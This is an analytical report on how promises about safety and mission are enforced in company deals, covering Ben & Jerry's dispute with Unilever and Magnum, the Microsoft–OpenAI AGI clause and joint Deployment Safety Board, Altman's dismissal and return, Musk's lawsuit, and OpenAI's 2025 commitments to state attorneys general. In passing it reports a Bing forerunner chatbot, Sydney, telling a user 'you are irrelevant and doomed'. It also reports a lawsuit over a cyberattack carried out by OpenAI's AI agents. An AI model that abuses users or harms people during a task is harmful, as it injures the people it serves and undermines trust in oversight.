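In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would let the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, expire at the end of 2022. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Unilever at first supported the decision, but Fried and Reiter write that Unilever objected. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence to the announcement promising that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that sentence. Fried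 and Reiter argue that the promise was unworkable because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by transferring the rights to run the business in Israel and the West Bank, including the Hebrew version of the trademark, so he no longer needed his licence renewed.

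The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever answered that it had the right to make the deal and that it had already closed. The wording of the board's veto did not help the directors, because it covered actions by the chief executive, and Unilever had made this deal itself.

The parties settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make two payments of $2.5 million, which Ben & Jerry's would pass on to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which Unilever could not unreasonably withhold. In 2023 Unilever also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Canaan Fair Trade, a Palestinian supplier, or on direct support for Palestinian almond farmers.

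These terms soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first two groups Mittal chose, which Fried and Reiter describe as supporters of a boycott of Israel. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Unilever then rejected Mittal's next two choices.

In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements on Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board (Fortune, 2024). The directors later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily. In 2025 Unilever also stopped funding the Foundation, accusing the trustees of resisting an audit. In its brief, the Foundation responds that Unilever had not asked for an audit in the previous 24 years and that this one found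 no wrongdoing. McQuiston (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* that the court later let the Foundation join the lawsuit.

### How Magnum emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept a stake of just under 20%. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Magnum had told investors the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. But within ten days of the spin-off, Magnum amended the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign a new code of conduct. The remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the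 eight directors had left by late January, and that the other two were both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* reports that Magnum denies removing anyone. Magnum says it could not re-elect the directors because they had become "ineligible", some by serving too long and others through misconduct or breaches of policy.

The agreement gives Magnum little support for the term limit. It defines an "Ineligible Director" as someone on the board in April 2000 who failed to tender their shares, publicly disparaged the deal or tried to obstruct it, and it sets no maximum length of service. If an owner could add any qualification through the bylaws, the ban on removing directors would do little to protect them. Magnum has a better argument about the code of conduct, because the agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code.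 The directors object that the new code went much further and would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

### The August 2026 ruling

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Castel relied on the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, which gave neither the Class I directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. He also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. He did not decide whether Unilever had censored Ben & Jerry's or forced out its chief executive, because at this stage he was ruling only on which claims could go ahead.

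| Subject of the claim | Source of the promise | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking public statements and overriding the board on mission and brand | 2000 merger agreement | The parties only | Dismissed |
| Replacing the chief executive without proper consultation | 2000 merger agreement | The parties only | Dismissed |
| Stopping the Foundation's annual funding | 2000 merger agreement | The parties only | Dismissed |
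| Removing directors and refusing to seat a nominee | 2000 merger agreement | Individual directors and rejected nominees | Survives in part: directors may challenge the new eligibility rules |
| Withholding $2.5 million meant for human rights groups | 2022 settlement | The parties, including the directors | Survives |
| Failing to pay $2 million a year for Palestinian almonds | 2023 amendment to the settlement | The parties, including the directors | Survives |

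DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* quotes the court acknowledging that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue. The directors had argued in their brief that Unilever's reading made the board's powers illusory, since Unilever would be policing itself. That describes the result fairly, but the drafters had specified clause by clause who could enforce what, and the directors were asking the judge to add enforcement rights.

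The payment claims probably survived because the directors could sue on the settlement in their own right, having negotiated it as Unilever's opponents. A general rule that courts enforce promises of money but not promises about a mission would not explain why the claim over the Foundation's annual funding, which was also a promise of money, failed. The survival of the payment claims is only a small victory so far, since Unilever and Magnum had agreed that they could proceed for now.

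A seller could avoid most of these problems with a few more sentences in the contract. For each promise about the mission, the contract should name someone outside the buyer's control who may enforce it, in the company's name if necessary and at the buyer's expense. The Ben & Jerry's drafters did much of this for Morgan and Furman, but only for secondary promises. The contract should also list all the grounds for disqualifying a director and prevent the owner from adding more through the bylaws. Any veto should cover the parent company and later owners as well as the chief executive. A buyer may refuse these terms or offer less money.

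The dispute has continued since the ruling. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that it was about "the heart and soul of Ben & Jerry's." In March 2026, Mittal filed a separate defamation suit in California. She accuses the companies of trying to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights, and they want the court to dismiss the suit. In September, Magnum alleged that she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

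### Do mission guardians defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, see Ben & Jerry's as a warning to AI companies. They study mission guardians, people or bodies empowered to put a company's stated purpose above its investors' returns, and especially guardians who choose their own successors. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push for profit, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and nobody can design a good incentive scheme for a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

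According to Fried and Reiter, the West Bank decision cost Unilever's investors billions of dollars and ended with a permanent Israeli business that the directors could not stop. Their other example is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire its chief executive in 2023. Anthropic is the only other company they know of with guardians whose mission conflicts so sharply with investors' interests. A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove the guardians, and Fried and Reiter expect any future company that appoints guardians to copy that safeguard.

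The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. Unilever faced lawsuits, divestment and much bad publicity. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion, about 6%, but it also released disappointing results at the time, and the headline of the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall blames rising commodity prices. They also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, but the Reuters headline they cite refers to a "GSK debacle" (Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business) and the arrival of an activist investor.

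Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors exceeded their mandate, because the company's historical mission covered only sustainability, philanthropy, support for nonprofits and opposition to certain ingredients. But the merger agreement describes its list of priorities as "illustrative", and the articles of incorporation refer to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities." The articles also call the mission "nonpartisan", which supports Fried and Reiter's case. Both readings are plausible because the mission was so broad. A promise to have outside experts test an AI model before release would leave less room for such disputes.

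Weak enforcement rights contributed at least as much as bad judgement to the directors' failure to advance their mission. Unilever made the Israeli business permanent over their objections, and they sued only after the deal had closed. They might have prevented the transfer if they had had advance notice and a clear right to stop it. Stronger rights could also have made the conflict more expensive for Unilever, so this objection answers only the half of the argument that concerns the mission. But Fried and Reiter accept that if guardians cost investors money while advancing their mission, one could say the arrangement had worked as intended.

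The sample is also too small to establish how often guardians fail. It includes only three companies, and the two where guardians failed had quite different arrangements. OpenAI's guardians controlled the whole business, while those at Ben & Jerry's had limited powers and no control over money or staff. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the small sample and disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers.

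They also concede that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked well enough for two decades. The evidence for those years comes largely from the directors' own court filings, so it may be biased in their favor. Still, the independent board long outlasted the promises about jobs and operations in Vermont that Morgan and Furman could enforce, which were due to expire after two and five years.

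## Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

Unlike Google and Unilever, which bought the companies to which they made their promises, Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI from July 2019, as well as its supplier of computing power and the main licensee of its technology. A nonprofit board kept legal control of OpenAI. Two parts of the partnership concerned safety, at least on paper. One excluded artificial general intelligence from Microsoft's licence, and the other made a joint board responsible for approving releases of powerful models.

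### What the AGI clause was for

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. That July it announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its nonprofit board would decide when a system met that definition.

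Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence had a plausible safety rationale. A company that owes a business partner the use of its most powerful technology can't easily hold that technology back. Under the exclusion, the nonprofit could have delayed or restricted AGI without giving Microsoft contractual grounds to complain. DeepMind's founders reportedly wanted their Ethics Board to have similar control. But the exclusion did not require OpenAI to test or delay anything, and Microsoft could still use any dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

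The charter's definition was also a poor basis for a contract. People can reasonably disagree about how much work a system must do, and how well, to outperform humans at "most" of it. The two companies also had opposing interests, since an early declaration would have freed OpenAI from the licence and a late one would have let Microsoft keep it longer.

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a test that was easier to measure. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in 2024 that a system would also have to be able to produce the maximum returns owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029. The wording that Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn the money first. In that case, someone would have had to judge a profit forecast.

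This definition works as a way of repaying investors, because Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could give it a full return, but it is a poor safety trigger. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have stayed in the licence if few customers would pay for it. The Decoder also reports an anonymous source's claim that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the claim is true, the exclusion was already much weaker than OpenAI's public descriptions suggested.

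### From an expert panel to no clause at all

The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's recapitalization, to require a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had imposed their own safety conditions on the recapitalization. Fortune reports that Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reached AGI. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

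The expert panel mainly protected Microsoft against a self-interested declaration by OpenAI. A verdict confirming the declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, as well as its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods unless that access had already expired in 2030. The panel was not a safety institution, because it had no say over whether or how OpenAI should release a system.

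| Date | Test for AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board applies the charter's definition | Commercial rights to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The system must also be able to generate about $100 billion for early investors | Commercial rights to AGI, though possibly only to technology developed after 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, and access to research methods if before 2030 |
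| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and kept it in force through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* comes to the same conclusion.

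The companies seem to have made the change for commercial reasons. According to The Decoder, which again relies on The Information, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves. OpenAI became free to use any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut off its rights.

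OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the clause never took anything away from Microsoft. It may have helped OpenAI indirectly, since the possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI some leverage whenever the two companies renegotiated. There is no public sign that OpenAI used this leverage to get a safety term. In practice the clause only divided property, and each revision moved it further from the idea that a nonprofit should control the most powerful systems.

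### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board dealt with safety much more directly. Microsoft (2023), in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any regulator required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a new product. Staff prepared detailed records for the board of the risks they had found, how they had dealt with them, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product.

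OpenAI (2023) told the same summit that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold." If that is accurate, each company had something close to a consent right over the other's riskiest releases. The board did not cover decisions to train a model. The first model the board reviewed was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The companies' descriptions omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the board, including its members' names, how many each company chose, how the board settled disagreements, and where the thresholds lay. They mention no members from outside the two companies, both of which wanted to bring products to market. It is also unclear whether a contract required the board's approval. Both companies expected the process to "evolve", which suggests that they could change it whenever they both agreed.

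Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less flattering account in June 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. He said that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. His main example was a new version of the Bing search engine, which Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board found out through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users. The board then did nothing to stop the wider release.

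Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But an apparently later version of the article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), describes Shaw as having "initially denied" the claims, which implies that Microsoft's answer changed. OpenAI's summit statement mentions "valuable lessons" from the board's review of GPT-4 but no test in India.

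Fortune (2023) found a complaint that an Indian user posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing launched. A Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told the user, "you are irrelevant and doomed." Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing but said it was based on earlier models, which the company had been testing in India since late 2020. The complaint is independent evidence that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot on the public, but it does not show which model the chatbot used.

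A book by the journalist Keach Hagey supports Kokotajlo's claim that the model was GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's nonprofit board. Hagey relied on insiders and Kokotajlo on what colleagues had told him, so the two accounts may share sources. Even so, together with Microsoft's apparent retreat from its denial, they make it more likely than not that the test used GPT-4 and skipped the review.

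If it did, better wording might not have prevented the board's failure. A right to refuse a release is little use to someone who learns of it from users' complaints. The board could still have objected before the wider launch, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a public quarrel over Bing would have put both at risk.

OpenAI seems to have had trouble following the process too. According to the same summary, Altman told the nonprofit's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. According to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had falsely claimed the company's lawyers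 had decided a new model did not need to go before the joint board.

### How Microsoft helped reverse a dismissal

By November 2023 the nonprofit's directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. Piedmont Exedra reports that Tasha McCauley, then a director, listed their concerns in a deposition played at the trial: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November.

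The directors were within their legal powers when they fired Altman. Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI that year, but it had no board seat or vote, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft and the employees used leverage from outside the board to bring Altman back within five days.

Computing power mattered most because it determined what threats the others could credibly make. OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres and could not have moved them elsewhere in a few days. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, which Sam Altman's dismissal did not affect. If OpenAI fell apart, Microsoft could keep selling products built on GPT-4, while OpenAI's directors would have very few resources to pursue their mission.

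Microsoft then offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, jobs leading a new AI research group, and indicated that their colleagues could join too. Employees who resign in protest usually give up their salaries and projects, but OpenAI's staff could expect to continue similar work, on the same computers, at a company that already had rights to the models. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

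Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many stood to make large sums, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman's return was the most likely way to save it. Nobody can say how many employees signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had acted badly. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup." Still, the pending sale fits the warning in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* about employees who hold equity.

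The directors gave in and rehired Altman rather than keep control of a company with hardly any staff. GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* notes that staff and Microsoft had pressed them to rehire him, and that most of the old directors then resigned. Altman's threat to leave was more credible than Hassabis's had been at DeepMind, because Altman already had somewhere to go and most of the company was ready to follow him.

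A week later, Fortune (2023) relayed reports that OpenAI would keep investors off its new board, and quoted a fund manager who expected Microsoft to "have something to say about it." OpenAI gave Microsoft only a non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were looking into AI partnerships. Microsoft had already shown that it could influence the choice of chief executive without a board seat.

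Fried makes the same criticism of OpenAI's directors as of those at Ben & Jerry's. He told Gioino that they lost their seats by trying to remove Altman, who kept his job, and that "it seems like overall safety has been harmed". Testimony from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gives this view some support. She worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and she left after the company decided in 2024 to dissolve her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI.

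Fried overstates the case in saying that every director who cared about safety has gone. Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board. OpenAI might have closed Campbell's team anyway, since she had watched the company turn from research towards products over several years. The directors' judgement was only part of the problem. They had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but the company depended on Microsoft, which could hire its staff and use its models without it. A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's employees would have weakened this threat, but competition law restricts such promises, and OpenAI would have had to ask for one years earlier, when it needed Microsoft's money.

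### Musk's donations and the time limit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, and he later accused Microsoft of helping them. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI could lawfully use the money only for a particular charitable purpose. He said OpenAI had broken the trust by turning a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity into a business that enriched insiders. Altman replied that Musk wanted to hobble a competitor to his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

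Michigan Public (2026) reports that the defendants in Musk's lawsuit might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

Musk's first difficulty was showing that his donations carried a binding condition. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that they had none, and that Musk therefore had no trust to enforce. Evidence about 2017 also hurt his case. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes discussions in which the founders considered a for-profit subsidiary with Musk as majority owner. He would have appointed four members of a twelve-person board, and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, one each. Musk told the jury that his majority was meant to shrink quickly. It is hard to argue that his donations forbade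 any for-profit arm if he was discussing one at the time, though he could still say that he had expected it to serve the nonprofit's research.

Musk's better evidence concerned how the nonprofit had treated its own interests. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified about Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization. In his opinion, Piedmont Exedra reports, the nonprofit gave up significant value in both deals without properly assessing what it got in return. He also said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review, as Musk's lawyers alleged Altman had done with GPT-4 Turbo. He was assuming the lawyers could prove their facts. When Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford,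 Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide these issues. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that he had three years to bring his claims and that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

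The dispute over timing depended on when the alleged breach had happened. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. The Daily Journal reports that the judge twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, because the timing was a question of fact for the jury. Musk's account does not fit easily with the reported AGI definition, which came from the same 2023 agreement and still referred to the maximum profits investors could receive. The agreement may have loosened the limits without removing them.

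Accounts of the outcome for Microsoft differ slightly. The Daily Journal says the jury cleared Microsoft because of the time limit, whereas Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says the jurors did not need to consider its role once they had rejected the main claims. Either way, nobody has ruled on whether Microsoft helped OpenAI break a promise.

A time limit of this kind makes a promise about a company's mission especially hard to enforce, because the company can change gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took a much larger investment in 2023 and adopted a new structure in 2025. A donor who sues over the first step may struggle to show that anything has gone wrong, but waiting for clear proof may mean missing the deadline. Musk could have reduced the problem with a written gift agreement that named the changes he would object to, required OpenAI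 to notify him of each one, and treated each as a separate breach. OpenAI might well have signed it, since it badly needed money in its early years.

Musk said he would appeal and accused the judge of using the jury as "a fig leaf." She had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as the one about when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans. Even if he won the appeal, he would still have to prove that his donations had created a trust.

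## The attorneys general and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

Elon Musk had to prove that his gifts to OpenAI carried a binding condition, and the jury found that he had sued too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a stronger position because state law already made them supervisors of OpenAI's nonprofit, and they could object to its recapitalization before it took effect. In October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments, several of which concern safety. Just over a year later, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out.

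### Why two state officials had leverage

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who sell its property too cheaply or use it for the wrong purpose, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco, so both states had a claim to supervise it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity," since its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

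The nonprofit's most important asset was its control of OpenAI's business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with charitable projects in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help analyse the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent a year and a half on his own investigation, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

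Either official could have gone to court to stop the recapitalization, and Jennings said publicly that her office was "not shy" about doing so. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI won could have delayed a structure it wanted so that it could raise money and sell shares to the public. In May 2025, after both officials had pressed it, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The final terms fell between the old structure and the December plan, as shown by a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

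| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Control of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

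The officials did not win back the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence now covers AGI. The warrant gives the nonprofit extra shares if OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold in value within 15 years, and the coalition worries that this could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when it should be cautious.

### What the memorandum requires

Bonta and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, agreed to the memorandum on 27 October 2025. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the new public benefit corporation that runs the business.

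Under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation must require directors deciding safety and security issues to consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against shareholders' returns. This is stricter than anything Delaware law requires by default, but a violation would be hard to prove. A director who approved a risky release could argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier, which takes a great deal of money. The paragraph also leaves "safety and security issues" undefined, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does.

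That committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Paragraph 9 requires the two companies to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization. The committee's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and cover both developing and releasing models. Neither the resolution nor the contract is public, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval. A promise between a parent and a company it controls is usually weak, as the DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's deals showed, but OpenAI must at least send this contract and any material amendments to Bonta.

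Paragraph 11 gives the committee its strongest power, which is to require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation must notify Bonta before making any material change to this authority. The paragraph does not oblige the committee to halt anything, so its value depends on who the members are and what they know.

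Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives whatever information its directors receive. This is a strong right to information, but it doesn't help if managers fail to tell the board something. OpenAI's former directors complained that Altman had misled them about safety approvals. Paragraph 13 partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

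In October 2025 every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, but a board is unlikely to dismiss its own members for caring too much about profit. Paragraph 14 therefore required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. The other shareholders can also remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so they could push out directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

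Several terms help outsiders check on OpenAI. OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission (paragraph 17). Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year (paragraph 18). The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move out of California (paragraph 19). The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete, and he can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to sue before a deal closes, but not a veto. The Ben & Jerry's directors did not have that time when Unilever transferred the Israeli business.

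Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no expiry date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing. Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the AGI clause whenever it suited them both, but OpenAI would need a public official's consent to end this agreement. That official also has an interest in California's economy. The memorandum's opening recitals list thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of annual economic impact for the state, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters there. A later attorney general might care more about these benefits than about safety.

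The memorandum is weaker on remedies. Unilever and Ben & Jerry's accepted in advance that any breach would justify an injunction, but Bonta and OpenAI agreed to no such term and set no penalties. They also called the commitments "Representations", which usually means statements of fact, although most of them concern future conduct. OpenAI could argue that it only had to put the promised structure in place at closing. That argument would probably fail, because the list begins "It is therefore agreed" and many of the terms plainly continue for years, but calling them covenants would have avoided the question. However, Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having told him the truth, so a serious falsehood could reopen the whole deal.

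### The promise to help a rival

Paragraph 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for carrying out the mission. The charter makes an unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI's leaders worried that a race in the last stages of development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a leading developer dropped out, the others would be under less pressure.

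A lawyer in Jennings's office described the charter as "one of the key concessions that we got." But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to bind the company legally. The memorandum clearly requires OpenAI to publish the charter and treats it as a guide to how the company will act, but it is less clear that anyone could sue OpenAI for continuing to compete.

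OpenAI would also judge whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI, and it would have strong commercial reasons to say no. Altman may not expect the situation to arise. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he predicted in August 2026 that by the end of the year OpenAI would be running something internally that he considered AGI. The coalition found that the promise was still on OpenAI's website in September, but that the company had given little indication of how it interpreted the promise.

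### Delaware's statement

Jennings's office issued a Statement of No Objection with 19 numbered terms. Not For Private Gain's point-by-point comparison matches all of them with paragraphs in the California memorandum, including the terms on the committee, the mission-only duty, the public reports and the notice period. The main California terms missing from the statement are those about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

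The Delaware version is easier to apply on one point. Under California's paragraph 14, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. According to the Delaware announcement, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who are not on OpenAI Group's board.

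Having two enforcers is useful because OpenAI would need to satisfy both before it could safely abandon a shared commitment. Jennings has a particularly strong claim to supervise the directors because their duties depend on Delaware law. Both officials have standing, which the public lacks (section 1). They can also challenge Foundation directors who neglect the mission, for example by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. As with paragraph 8, they would need evidence of the directors' motives.

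### The first year

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

The testimony was sworn, and the record it describes compares well with that of the joint Deployment Safety Board, which reportedly did nothing after Microsoft skipped its review. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes don't identify the models or give the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays. The committee has had its current powers since September 2024, so it may have made one or both requests before the memorandum existed. In that case, the testimony would show that the attorneys general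 preserved a working safeguard, though not that they created one.

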